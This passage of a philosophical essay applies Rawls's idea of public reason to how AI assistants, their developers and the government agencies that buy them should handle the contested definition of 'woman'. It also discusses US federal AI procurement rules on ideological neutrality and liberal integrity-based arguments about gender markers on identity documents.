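Competition, however, gives users a choice only if the competitors differ. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar policies on contested questions, and the assistants in QueerAF's audit gave similar explanations of why some people are trans. Someone who wants a different default may gain little by switching between them. But a country's newspapers can also agree, and that does not oblige each of them to be neutral. Businesses can build products that give the same models different instructions, and people with the technical skill can adapt an openly available model. Concentration would be a more serious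 objection if the few companies with the best models let no one build products that take a different stance.

Users are not free to leave an assistant that somebody else has chosen for them. A pupil uses the one the school has bought, and a person asking about a benefit uses the one on the agency's website. American public offices already buy assistants in bulk. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* describes an agreement, since terminated, that made Anthropic's products available to all three branches of the federal government through pre-negotiated contracts. The newspaper comparison fails in these settings, but the duty to follow public reason falls first on the officials who choose and instruct the assistant, because it already bound them before the purchase.

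Schools are a harder case than offices because Rawls counts institutions of learning at all levels as part of the background culture, yet holds that citizens must settle the question of prayer in public schools by political values. He cites the 1784–85 debate over establishing the Anglican Church in Virginia, in which Patrick Henry argued that Christian knowledge preserved the peace of society and James Madison answered that civil order did not require an established church. Neither argument depended on whether Christianity was true. A school board that wants its assistant to teach one conception of womanhood would need similar reasons, but a teacher who explains the philosophical arguments for that conception in class would not.

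Newspaper readers can usually also tell what kind of paper they are reading. An assistant's default is harder to see, because it may show only in a pronoun in a draft email or in an unrequested correction. A user who never learns that the assistant has a stance has no reason to leave. The comparison with newspapers therefore fails even where users have many assistants to choose from, though disclosure would largely fix this. A developer could tell users which conception the assistant uses and let them change it. To do so honestly, the developer would first have to measure the defaults its model learned from training text.

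### Scale, dependence and public deliberation

A stronger case for binding developers rests on their influence. One company's default can appear in conversations with hundreds of millions of people, including conversations in which they work out what they think about a proposed law. Some users come to rely on an assistant for advice and schoolwork, and may find it hard to give up. If political decisions are legitimate partly because citizens have deliberated freely, a company that quietly shapes that deliberation affects how legitimate the decisions are.

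Rawls shared part of this concern. He thought that corporate and other organised interests distort public discussion through campaign money, and that democracy requires an informed public. He proposed publicly financed elections and public occasions for serious discussion as remedies, but did not ask companies to give up their own views.

Rawls's treatment of the family seems to offer the argument more support. The family is an association, yet Rawls places it in the basic structure because it raises children and passes a society's culture from one generation to the next. An assistant that children consult every day might come to take on some of this role. But the comparison supports less than its defenders need, because Rawls denies that political principles apply directly to a family's internal life. He does not require parents to raise their children by those principles, but he does require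 that wives and children keep their full rights as citizens. A developer that belonged to the basic structure on the same terms would have to respect its users' rights, but could still hold a view about what a woman is.

The main weakness of the argument is that size alone does not make a body a state. A church can have more members than many countries have citizens, and Rawls would still exempt its teaching. He distinguishes political power by the fact that it is always coercive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes coercion as the standard object of public justification. A developer can close an account or give a biased answer, but it cannot fine or imprison a user who disagrees.

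However, not all the grounds philosophers give for public reason depend on state coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes several grounds, which have different implications for a private company, although their defenders were not writing about AI.

Larmore grounds the requirement in respect, because coercing people for reasons they could not reasonably accept treats them merely as means. This applies to a developer only when somebody forces people to use its product. Quong grounds it in justice, because it is how citizens can know that the terms of their shared political life are fair. His account could cover political institutions that coerce nobody, but not a private company's definitions, which are not political terms. In *The Scope of Public Reason*, Quong (2004) also rejects three arguments for limiting the requirement to constitutional essentials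 and basic justice. The broader view would extend it, where possible, to every political decision through which citizens coerce one another. That still leaves out a company's ordinary product decisions.

Gaus extends public justification furthest, to everyday morality. He argues that people may make moral demands of others only if those others have sufficient reasons of their own to comply. An assistant that tells a user "You ought to call your colleague 'she'" conveys a moral demand, as does one that tells a user to stop doing so. On Gaus's account, each demand would need a justification from the user's point of view. Defining "woman" is not in itself a moral demand, so his account restricts moralising more than it restricts definitions. Because the account also applies to newspapers and neighbours, it gives developers no special duty.

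Scale and dependence can still support a weaker duty to be impartial. Rawls says that associations have their own standards of justice, which depend on their nature and role. A company that offers an assistant to everyone as an impartial source of information has chosen a role closer to a reference librarian's than a columnist's. As more users rely on that description, a hidden bias can cause more harm. The duty comes from what the company has led users to expect, so a developer that openly sells a gender-critical or trans-affirming assistant does not have it.

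### The American purchasing order

Governments also influence assistants by deciding which ones to buy. The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. Trump added that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

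In the order's statement of purpose, Trump describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. He includes in it the suppression of facts about sex and the incorporation of "concepts like" critical race theory and "transgenderism". One of his examples, which closely resembles the test case in OpenAI's Model Spec, is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. He defines neither "transgenderism" nor "woman", so a developer cannot tell from the text whether he objects to the identity-based conception, to using a trans person's chosen pronouns, or to any mention of gender identity.

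That makes the effect on the three rules uncertain. An identity-based rule hidden from users would breach the neutrality principle. The same rule might comply if the developer published it, because the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts or specifications. A hidden sex-based rule should also breach the principle if defining womanhood is an ideological judgment, but an official who relied on the statement of purpose might treat the sex-based definition as fact. A default that nobody intended would not be prohibited, whichever view it favored.

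In December 2025, the budget director issued later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and did not mention sex or gender. Agencies must ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that breach the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance will lapse after two years unless the director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

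The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, went further. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, its final contract clause drops a draft ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026.

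A day later the Pentagon issued contract templates that keep both original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, though military buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. A developer selling the same assistant to both buyers could therefore face different wording about neutrality.

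### Whether a purchasing rule can be neutral

Public reason may not govern purchasing at all. Choosing a supplier coerces nobody directly, and few purchases involve constitutional essentials. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle, how a state should spend lottery proceeds, which seems a proper subject for public reason even though the spending is not coercive. Buying an assistant that tells citizens about their rights seems at least as suitable a subject, though buying one to summarise cybersecurity incidents is much further from Rawls's concerns.

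Where public reason does apply, the test is justificatory neutrality, which concerns the reasons for a rule rather than its effects. The order's two operative principles could pass, because people on every side can want truthful answers and can object when a developer hides a political judgment in a product their taxes pay for. The statement of purpose is harder to defend because it lists a concept associated with one side of the gender dispute as part of a destructive ideology and lists nothing from the other side. If a later president signed the same two principles but named "gender-critical ideology" as the danger, people who hold the sex-based conception would reasonably doubt that the government meant to treat them neutrally.

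Supporters can reply that Trump was describing real failures, and that a rule against bias has to mention the bias that prompted it. This justifies the order's examples of inaccurate images, such as a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It does not justify counting it as a defect to incorporate a disputed concept, since an assistant cannot report the dispute about gender without using both sides' concepts. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports Trump's remark at the signing that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The remark makes the neutral reading less likely, though the order's text is better evidence of what it requires.

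The GSA's clause comes closer to passing because it names no side. Its weakness is the word "ideological". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the term "could mean very different things to different people" and worried that officials might use it to exclude vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause was less open to political misuse than the drafts, but still allowed some. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing their tests and scoring. Vought mentions paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic uses, as one kind of bias evaluation.

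### Which uses bring which duty

The strength of the duty depends on whether the state exercises power over people through the assistant, whether they can avoid the assistant, and what its provider has led them to expect.

| Use of the assistant | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| A court or public agency uses it to decide or explain people's basic rights | Full | The officials; the developer through its contract with them |
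| A state school requires pupils to use it | Full on Quong's broader view; on Rawls's narrower view, only where basic justice is at stake | The school authority |
| A company offers it to the general public as impartial | Weaker | The developer |
| A private employer requires staff to use it | Weaker | The employer, and the developer for what it discloses |
| A church, campaign or company offers it with a declared viewpoint to adults who choose it | None beyond honesty and respect for users' legal rights | Nobody |

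Under the full duty, officials need a public justification for any conception of gender they instruct the assistant to treat as settled. The weaker duty requires a developer to find out its assistant's default, tell users plainly what it is, and make it easy to change. This duty does not by itself forbid a disclosed sex-based or identity-based default, although such a default is hard to reconcile with a claim to impartiality.

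One product can fall under several of these headings. OpenAI owes the weaker duty to a woman who asks ChatGPT at home what a woman is. If her government made ChatGPT the only way to apply for a passport, the assistant's answers about the sex marker would carry the state's authority, and the responsible officials would owe her the full duty.

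## What public reason allows a developer to build in

Suppose a government benefits agency buys an assistant to tell people what they are entitled to. The officials who instruct it have to choose among the sex-based, identity-based and report-the-dispute rules. Under public reason, they owe citizens a justification for the rule, using reasons they can give to people whose conception of womanhood differs from theirs. They do not have to establish which conception is true.

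### The test

Rawls's account supports a four-step test, though he offers no checklist himself. Officials state the rule, list the reasons for it, remove every reason that depends on a religious, philosophical or moral doctrine that reasonable citizens dispute, and ask whether the remaining reasons justify the rule.

Rawls applies nearly this test to marriage law. He thinks a government has a legitimate interest in the orderly reproduction of society, which includes raising children. Opposition to same-sex marriage as such goes beyond that interest and reflects a religious or moral doctrine, so officials must drop it. An argument that same-sex marriage damages children's upbringing would be admissible and would then be judged on the evidence. People can therefore give both public and non-public reasons for the same policy.

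Rawls uses reciprocity as the standard for excluding reasons. People who propose terms of cooperation must believe that their fellow citizens could reasonably agree to those terms as equals, free from domination and manipulation. It is not enough that others understand the reason, since Servetus, the theologian whom Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead. Officials must also sincerely believe that their public reasons are sufficient. They may cite a religious or philosophical doctrine as well, provided that in due course they give public reasons that justify the rule without it.

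In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) argues that an official who is sure one conception is correct should still set it aside because of the burdens of judgment, his term for the causes of disagreement among people who are reasoning well. They include the difficulty of weighing different kinds of evidence and different kinds of values. The dispute about who counts as a woman fits this description, since people have to weigh reproductive biology, ordinary usage, trans people's accounts of themselves and the purposes the word "woman" serves. Someone who accepts the burdens can still believe that her own view is true, and gives up only the use of political power to repress other reasonable views.

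Rawls treats secular philosophy the same way as religion, so his test applies to a definition of "woman" even if that definition is not a doctrine about how to live. When a legislature considers criminalising homosexual relations, he says, the question is whether the law would infringe citizens' civil rights, and a sound philosophical account of the human good is as irrelevant as a belief about sin. By the same standard, officials may not base their rule on Byrne's argument from vocabulary or Haslanger's theory of oppression, however good those arguments are. This is a real drawback, because one of them may be right.

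### What survives from biology

Scientific findings are not contested doctrines in this sense. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, limits public reason to the methods and knowledge of common sense, and to the procedures and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". He does so because people who agree on principles but share no rules of evidence cannot tell whether a policy satisfies those principles. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* objects that Rawls never explains when science counts as non-controversial, or why controversial findings should be excluded. This gap is serious for research on contested medical treatments, but much less so for the basic facts of reproduction.

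Biologists distinguish the sexes by gametes, or reproductive cells. Female bodies are the kind that produces large gametes (eggs), and male bodies are the kind that produces small ones (sperm). The agency's assistant can state this without adding that some people believe it. It can also say that intersex conditions make some individuals hard to classify.

These facts imply nothing about who is a woman without a further premise, such as "a woman is an adult human female", which is the sex-based conception itself. Haslanger could accept every finding about gametes and still reject that premise. Likewise, laboratory tests and hospital records can show who supplied an egg and who gave birth, but not whether the word "mother" should apply to the egg donor, the surrogate or the person who adopts the child.

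Byrne could reply that the further premise is also a fact, though one about English, and he may be right. But the evidence for it would then be about how people speak, which he and Dembroff disagree on, and the officials could not cite biology to support it.

### The verdict on the three rules

The main reasons that people might give for each rule sort as follows.

| Reason | Rule it supports | Does it survive? |
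|---|---|---|
| God created human beings male and female | Sex-based | No, it rests on a religious doctrine |
| "Woman" simply means adult human female | Sex-based | No, it is the philosophical claim in dispute |
| Institutions must be able to identify and remedy unfair treatment of females | Sex-based | Yes |
| Each person is the author of their own gender | Identity-based | No, it rests on a contested ideal of autonomy |
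| Trans people must be able to deal with public offices as equals | Identity-based | Yes |
| There is no truth about what a woman is | Report-the-dispute | No, it is a further philosophical claim |
| Officials should not use public authority to settle a question on which reasonable citizens disagree | Report-the-dispute | Yes |

Two of the surviving reasons appeal to equal civic standing. This is a moral value, but officials don't have to set it aside, because Rawls builds it into the idea of a reasonable citizen. Reasonable citizens regard one another as free and equal and offer one another fair terms. Someone who would deny women the vote, or turn trans people away from a benefits office, has rejected the premise on which citizens owe each other public reasons. Rawls also includes the freedom and equality of women in his list of political values.

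The sex-based rule still has a substantial reason behind it, because an agency cannot discover that employers are dismissing pregnant workers, or explain maternity pay, if its assistant gives evasive answers about sex. But this only supports speaking plainly about sex where sex matters, and the word "female" is usually enough for that. When a political argument comes close to a philosophical controversy, Rawls asks for the least that must be asserted, in its least controversial form. Treating the meaning of "woman" as settled in every conversation asserts more than the agency needs.

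Evidence could justify particular exceptions. If women were missing cervical screening because the assistant wrote "people with a cervix", health officials would have a public reason to write "women" in those messages. They could defend the wording by its effect on screening, without a theory of womanhood. An assistant can also state legal definitions as law, so a British agency's assistant should report what "woman" means in the Equality Act, whatever the officials think a woman is.

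The surviving reason for the identity-based rule supports equal access, accurate advice and an assistant that does not comment gratuitously on a claimant's sex. It may also support using the name and pronouns a claimant gives, if officials can defend the practice as a matter of mutual respect and workable administration. It does not require officials to treat gender identity as what makes someone a woman. An appeal to self-determination does not establish that requirement either. Rawls distinguishes political autonomy, which is citizens' legal independence and equal share in political power, from moral autonomy, the ideal of a life that one has critically examined and chosen. Everyone must respect political autonomy, but the state may not impose moral autonomy, because many religious citizens reasonably reject it. Some trans people will answer that equal standing already includes recognition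 as women or men. Their argument depends on how far a liberal right to integrity extends.

The report-the-dispute rule is best justified on the general question "What is a woman?" Its surviving reason is sufficient there, and a second public reason supports it because citizens who deliberate about laws on sex and gender need to know what the disagreement is. Officials must not defend the rule by claiming that there is no truth about gender. Rawls denies that avoiding a controversy implies scepticism about it, and scepticism would contradict both Byrne and Bettcher.

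Public reason allows the rule only with a limit. The assistant may report disagreement about whether trans women are women, but it may not present as an open question whether trans women, or any other women, are entitled to vote, sue or claim benefits. This conclusion does not bind a company that owes only a weaker duty because it serves the general public as an impartial source, but the company could use the same reasoning to defend itself.

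How long such a rule would last depends on why people accept it. Rawls recalls that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only as a truce. Each side thought a ruler should suppress the other's errors, and would have resumed the suppression once it was strong enough. Gender-critical and trans-inclusive campaigners might likewise accept the rule of reporting the dispute only because neither side can get its own definition built in. Someone who accepted the rule on principle would keep it even after her own side had won control of the agency.

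### Neutral reasons with unequal effects

The report-the-dispute rule will not affect all views equally. In a town where nearly everyone assumes that women are adult human females, an assistant that describes three conceptions of womanhood will make the local view look less certain. In a trans support group, the same answer will publicize a view that members find hurtful. If neutrality required affecting every way of life equally, no rule about gender could be neutral, including a rule that the assistant stay silent.

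Public reason requires neutrality only in how a policy is justified (justificatory neutrality), so the policy's effects can be very unequal. Rawls expects some doctrines to decline under a fair constitution, and he asks their adherents to support it anyway. An equal-pay law, for example, burdens an employer who thinks men should be breadwinners more than one who doesn't, but officials can justify the law by appealing to fair opportunity.

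Some feminists distrust neutrality of either kind, fearing that it protects the existing hierarchy. If feminism is one contested moral view among many, a state that avoids contested views cannot act on it, and men keep their advantages. In the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Liberalism’s Identity Irresolution*, Gutmann makes a similar complaint on behalf of excluded groups generally, describing state neutrality as a silence that exclusive categories of identity have filled.

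McGill-Rutherford (2017), in *Liberal Neutrality and Gender Justice*, replies that many such objections mistake the kind of neutrality that political liberalism requires. Policies need a neutral justification, but neither their effects nor the content of public reasons has to be neutral. Rawls, for example, appeals to equal citizenship to defend measures that would change many households. If women's larger share of childcare is a basic cause of their inequality, he wants society to equalise the burden or compensate them for it. He also suggests that a wife who raises the children should be entitled to half of what her husband earns during the marriage.

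Yet Rawls also allows a traditional division of labour to continue where it is fully voluntary, and feminists can doubt how voluntary a choice is when a woman has grown up expecting to make it. The philosophers Lori Watson and Christie Hartley give the fullest reply to this doubt in *Equal Citizenship and Public Reason* (2018). They argue that citizens cannot offer each other reasons as equals, as reciprocity requires, if one group dominates another or if some people's words count for less because of who they are. They conclude that reciprocity obliges a liberal state to dismantle social hierarchies that undermine equal citizenship, including those that persist without any discriminatory law. On this view, feminists who demand substantive equality for women are asking for what public reason itself requires. Watson and Hartley apply the argument to care work, marriage and prostitution.

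Watson and Hartley's account changes what officials should examine before they approve a default. They should examine even inherited habits of speech that are old or unintended, because these too may help to keep a group subordinate. But the account does not settle the choice between the sex-based and identity-based rules. A gender-critical feminist can argue that women lose the means to describe their subordination if "woman" no longer refers to sex. A trans woman can argue that an official assistant that classes her as a man marks her as an inferior sort of citizen. Both arguments are admissible under the account, and both rest on claims about social effects that can be investigated. Critics may fairly add that deciding what counts as a hierarchy requires social theory, which can be as contested as the definitions it was meant to avoid.

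### Whether reporting the dispute takes a side

Trans people can object that the report-the-dispute rule treats who they are as a topic for debate. An official assistant does not tell Catholics or left-handed people that opinion is divided about what they are. On this view, telling a trans woman that her womanhood is disputed already treats her as less than other women, whose status nobody debates.

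Gender-critical feminists object for the opposite reason. They think the answer is a plain fact, so an assistant that reports a dispute concedes half the argument, as it would if it reported a dispute about the shape of the Earth. Gutmann, in the University of Chicago Divinity School essay, says many feminists believe that trans women have introduced radical doubts about a definition on which women's rights depend. He answers that campaigners for the vote and for reproductive freedom never needed an exclusive definition of a woman. This answer is weaker than it looks, because those campaigners could rely on a shared practice of telling who the women were. People seldom need to define a word when almost everyone agrees on how to apply it.

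Both objections can hold at once, because a badly written answer could wrong both groups. They also share a serious point, that setting a question aside is not morally neutral if somebody's freedom depends on the answer. Sandel pressed this point against Rawls in a 1994 review titled *Political Liberalism*, after Rawls's book. In his debates with Lincoln, Stephen Douglas wanted national politics to set aside the question of whether slavery was wrong, because Americans disagreed about it. Sandel asks how political liberalism can reject Douglas's position without relying on a comprehensive moral view.

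Rawls can reply that slavery was never a question of this sort, because no reason for enslaving people could satisfy reciprocity. Public reason therefore condemns it without help from any wider doctrine. What the agency's assistant should say then depends on whether the dispute about "woman" is about equal citizenship. The general dispute is not, because people can disagree about the definition and still agree, as many do, that trans people and women are entitled to equal rights. Some narrower questions, such as whether an office may refuse to serve a trans claimant, are much closer to being about equal citizenship, and on those the assistant should state the claimant's rights and not survey opinion.

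This answers only part of the trans objection. An accurate account of a disagreement can still demean someone who did not ask for it. A trans woman asking when her payment will arrive does not need a summary of the philosophical literature, and mutual respect gives officials a public reason to instruct the assistant not to volunteer one. The same instruction should protect a woman who says she needs advice "as a woman" and does not want to hear that the term is contested.

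The officials can tell gender-critical feminists that the assistant states the biology as fact and reports disagreement only about what the word means. Many will find this unsatisfactory because they think the meaning is just as plain. The rule does take a position here, since it presupposes that the people who disagree are reasonable, which anyone who thinks the matter is settled will reject. Rawls concedes that a political view may sometimes have to assert part of a contested doctrine, and the officials can defend the rule as the one that asserts least. It requires each side to accept that others disagree in good faith, while either alternative would require one side to accept that public authority has declared it mistaken.

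### When public reasons run out

Another worry is that the test excludes so many reasons that none are left to decide with. Rawls wants a political conception of justice to be complete, meaning that its values can give a reasonable answer to all or nearly all questions about constitutional essentials and basic justice. How to define "woman" in general conversation is not such a question, so completeness does not require the state to have a definition. Whether a refuge may admit only females is much closer to being one, and people can weigh political values such as safety, privacy and equal access to services in deciding it.

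People will order those values differently, and Rawls does not count this as a failure. Just as a judge may not fall back on her own politics when the legal arguments in a hard case seem evenly balanced, citizens may not fall back on their religion or philosophy when public reasons seem evenly balanced. They vote for the ordering of political values that they sincerely think most reasonable. If everyone does so, the result is legitimate and binding, although it may not be correct. Catholics who lose a vote on abortion can accept the law as legitimate and go on arguing against it.

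The agency faces a small version of this problem when a caseworker asks the assistant to draft a letter about a trans claimant. Officials might tell the assistant to use the pronouns the claimant has asked for, out of respect, or to repeat the claimant's name instead, so that staff with different convictions can sign the letter. Public reasons support each policy, and two agencies could legitimately choose differently. But the choice is legitimate only if it comes from a process that citizens can endorse. A vendor that makes the choice through its training data has gone through no such process, so officials who answer to the public should make it and publish it.

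Better procedures would not resolve every part of a dispute about gender. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls separates conflicts between doctrines from conflicts of status, including those of gender and race, and says that the burdens of judgment will always limit agreement. The dispute about womanhood involves all three, so a rule that deals fairly with the competing doctrines may not ease the conflict over status.

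### Who counts as reasonable

If "reasonable" meant "accepts that trans women are women", or "accepts that sex determines who is a woman", the test would be circular. Rawls invites the suspicion of circularity when he says that a doctrine is "politically unreasonable" if it places religious or philosophical truth above the politically reasonable, and that within his theory nothing more need be said.

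His definition of reasonable people is less partisan than that remark. It requires them to offer others fair terms as equals and keep to those terms even when they would gain by breaking them, and to accept the consequences of the burdens of judgment. Neither condition is about gender. A gender-critical feminist who supports equal civil rights for trans people can meet both, and so can a trans activist who defends the right of gender-critical feminists to speak and organise. People on either side fail them if they would use the state to silence the other side or strip its members of their rights.

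Accepting the burdens of judgment is the more doubtful condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's account of them controversial and cites Wenar among its critics. Wenar objected that many religious believers would support a liberal constitution but do not accept this explanation of why others reject their faith. Many people who argue about gender are in the same position. Some think their opponents are driven by ideology, others think their opponents are prejudiced, and neither group attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of the question. If officials counted all of them as unreasonable, they would be justifying their rule to only a small part of the public. They do better to require only a willingness to live with others on fair terms. That test includes more people, but it leaves officials with less to say to a citizen who asks why they take her opponents' view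 seriously.

### Whether models already reason behind a veil of ignorance

Some researchers have suggested that language models might come close to impartiality without any such test. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, questioned seven mid-2025 assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven ranked the moral values of care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. On a dozen scales of political ideology, six placed themselves to the left of their own estimate of a typical American, while Gemini showed no measurable lean.

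The researchers deny that this is an error to correct. They argue that a model has no gender, class or ethnicity of its own, and so tends to answer according to what would be best for everyone. They compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own sex, race, talents or place in society. They add that models are "not quite there yet" because the training data are incomplete and unrepresentative.

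Their own evidence suggests more ordinary explanations. They describe the training text as disproportionately urban, college-educated and Western, and think that raters reward inclusive language. They also compared a small Llama model before and after fine-tuning and found the tuned version 11% more liberal on average, but that average depends heavily on one scale, which measures sexist attitudes. The other eleven scales shifted by about 3% on average. The untuned model also scored at the liberal extreme of one scale and near the authoritarian extreme of another, so it may not have been expressing a coherent outlook. To the extent that fine-tuning does produce the lean, the lean comes from people who know their own place in society.

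Lacking a biography is also different from being behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls's choosers settle principles for a society's basic institutions and must be prepared to occupy any position in that society, whereas the study asked models about matters such as gun control and progressive taxation. None of its seven current issues concerned the meaning of "woman". Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, adds that not knowing who one is does not determine what one would choose. The economist Harsanyi, for example, imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone and arrived at utilitarianism, which Rawls rejected.

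Even a model that reasoned exactly like Rawls's choosers would not have supplied a public justification. For Rawls, that requires an argument addressed to other people, from premises they could accept to conclusions they could accept. A model's lean to the left or right is a pattern in its answers, and it gives a citizen who receives one of those answers no reason to agree, even if most models would answer the same way. Neuman now accepts much of this and writes that models cannot make a distribution legitimate simply by recommending it.

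He also proposes ways to test whether a model is impartial or only sounds fair. Researchers could vary the identity assigned to the person making a decision, or describe invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans" to see whether familiar labels had affected the result. The benefits agency could adapt the method by asking its assistant the same question as a trans woman, as a gender-critical feminist and with no description. If the answers differed, the officials would have found a fault to correct, but consistent answers would not show which rule they can justify, because an assistant would pass whether it gave every user the sex-based definition or the identity-based one.

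## Two liberal accounts of what trans people are owed

Two recent papers disagree about whether liberal principles entitle trans people to recognition as women or men. Cosker-Rowland (2025), in *Freedom of Gender*, argues that a basic liberal right entitles trans people to identity documents that do not contradict their gender identity. Lawford-Smith (2026), in *What does trans inclusion in a liberal state require?*, argues that the state must protect trans people from discrimination but need only tolerate their beliefs about gender.

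Both philosophers draw on the political theorist Cécile Laborde's account of integrity but disagree about what it implies. Cosker-Rowland criticises Lawford-Smith's earlier work, and Lawford-Smith replies directly. Nobody else seems to have published a reply to either paper yet.

### Integrity as a protected interest

Liberals agree that a state may not force people to attend Mass, but they disagree about whether the reason for this protects only religion. Laborde argues in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) that religion is not unique. It combines claims about truth, symbols, moral duties and ways of life, and people without a religion can have commitments that matter in the same ways. In *Reply*, her answer to critics of the book, Laborde says that her view "disaggregates the notion of religion".

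For individuals, the law should protect integrity, which Laborde defines as "an ideal of congruence between one's ethical commitments and one's actions". A person's commitments can come from her sense of who she is, what her life is about, what kind of person she should be, or which way of life is good for her. Laborde distinguishes commitments from preferences by how people feel when they don't act on them. Someone who acts against a commitment feels shame, guilt or remorse, whereas someone who misses out on a preference feels regret at most. An atheist who refuses on principle to fight in a war therefore has the same kind of claim as a religious pacifist.

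An integrity right is pro tanto, meaning that it counts unless something weightier defeats it. Laborde excludes trivial and morally abhorrent commitments, then asks whether a law disproportionately burdens the remaining ones. The burden must be direct and severe, and lifting it must not defeat the law's purpose or place an unreasonable burden on others. A Sikh builder who wears a turban instead of a safety helmet meets this test because the added physical risk is his own. Integrity rights are also mostly negative, so a believer has a right to make a pilgrimage without interference but not to have others pay for it.

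Laborde also allows exemptions for some associations. A church may appoint only male clergy, and a support group for female rape victims may refuse a male manager. To qualify, an association must be formally constituted, its members must be free to leave and must identify with its purpose, and the exclusion must serve that purpose.

### From freedom of religion to freedom of gender

Since May 2020, Hungary has not let trans people change their legal gender or take a first name from the official list for the other sex. Kansas, Texas, Florida and several other American states have since stopped changes to the sex recorded on birth certificates and driving licences, and the US federal government did the same for passports in early 2025.

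Cosker-Rowland compares these laws with the treatment of ethnic Malays in Malaysia. The state registers them as Muslims at birth, whatever they or their families believe, and prints "Muslim" on their identity documents. It can fine them for not fasting or praying. Most Malaysian states never allow a change of registration, and others may first require months or years in a re-education centre. The argument generalises from what is wrong with this system:

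1. A state violates a basic liberal right when it labels people as Muslim against their convictions and holds them to that label.
2. The best explanation of this right is a more general right to live with integrity, which protects non-religious commitments too.
3. Many trans people judge that they ought to live as the gender they identify with, or that an authentic, good or meaningful life for them requires it. These are commitments of the kind that integrity protects.
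4. A document that contradicts their gender identity makes them present themselves as something they believe they are not, and often leads others to treat them accordingly.
5. Trans people therefore have a pro tanto right to documents that do not contradict their gender identity.
6. Only very good evidence that this would violate other people's basic rights, or seriously harm them, could outweigh the right, and there is no such evidence.
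7. States must therefore make it fairly easy for trans people to avoid a contradictory marker.

The argument moves from religion to integrity by following Rawls, who based religious freedom on people's capacity to form and pursue their own views of what is good and right. Someone could instead accept a narrower basis, such as Nussbaum's, which is the search for life's ultimate meaning. Cosker-Rowland replies that many trans people reach their view of how to live through such a search, so most of the argument would still hold.

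The claim about documents combines two effects. In Cosker-Rowland's example, Alexa is a trans woman whom strangers take to be a woman but whose documents say she is a man. When she shows them, other people may start treating her as a man. She has also presented herself as a man, which she regards as false, whether or not the person checking the documents cares. The second effect matters for trans people whom strangers never take to be the gender they identify with, because those strangers learn nothing new from their documents.

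Cosker-Rowland claims that the argument needs no theory of what a woman is. A devout Muslim who thinks that leaving Islam is a grave error can still oppose compulsory registration, and someone who holds the sex-based conception can similarly oppose making Alexa carry a document marked "male". The argument does assume that people take "male" on an adult's passport to mean "man". A critic could say that the marker only records a bodily fact, like a date of birth. Cosker-Rowland answers that some governments, including Australia's, say their passports record gender, and that the marker affects the holder in the same way whatever it officially records. This is a good answer about the burden on Alexa, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give a state's interest in recording sex accurately.

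In considering whether anything outweighs the right, Cosker-Rowland replies to Lawford-Smith and Stock's earlier argument that making changes easy would let violent men, and trans women who share some of men's risk factors, into women's spaces. Cosker-Rowland contends that this could not justify a total ban or a surgery requirement, because a state could instead require some months of living in the new gender or of hormone treatment. A predatory man would be unlikely to go through that when he could just walk in. A surgery requirement would also exclude most trans people, since up to 90% of trans women and 95% of trans men have not had genital surgery.

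More than thirty countries let people change their gender marker by declaration, and Cosker-Rowland finds no evidence that this increased harm to women in toilets. A lack of evidence is weaker support than a finding of no effect, but at least one study, of American localities that let trans women use women's facilities, did find no effect. Cosker-Rowland also places the burden of proof on those who would restrict the right. That is reasonable if the right is as basic as religious freedom, so the argument depends heavily on its earlier steps.

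The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A passport marked "female" does not determine who may enter a women's race, prison or refuge, and World Athletics bars trans women who have gone through male puberty whatever their documents show. Cosker-Rowland says the argument has no bearing on whether excluding trans women from women-only spaces should be unlawful. A state could also respect the right by leaving gender markers off everyone's documents (decertification).

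### Why integrity, and not harm, privacy or autonomy

Harm seems a simpler basis for the right, but it raises several problems. There is some evidence of harm: in a 2015 American survey, a quarter of trans respondents said they had been verbally harassed because they had to use documents that contradicted their gender identity. But Cosker-Rowland points out that an X marker may expose a non-binary person to more abuse, since strangers would otherwise assume they were a woman or a man. A right based on harm would also disappear in a society where nobody was hostile to trans people. And if frustrating any strong preference counts as harm, people who hate showing their date of birth would have a right to remove it.

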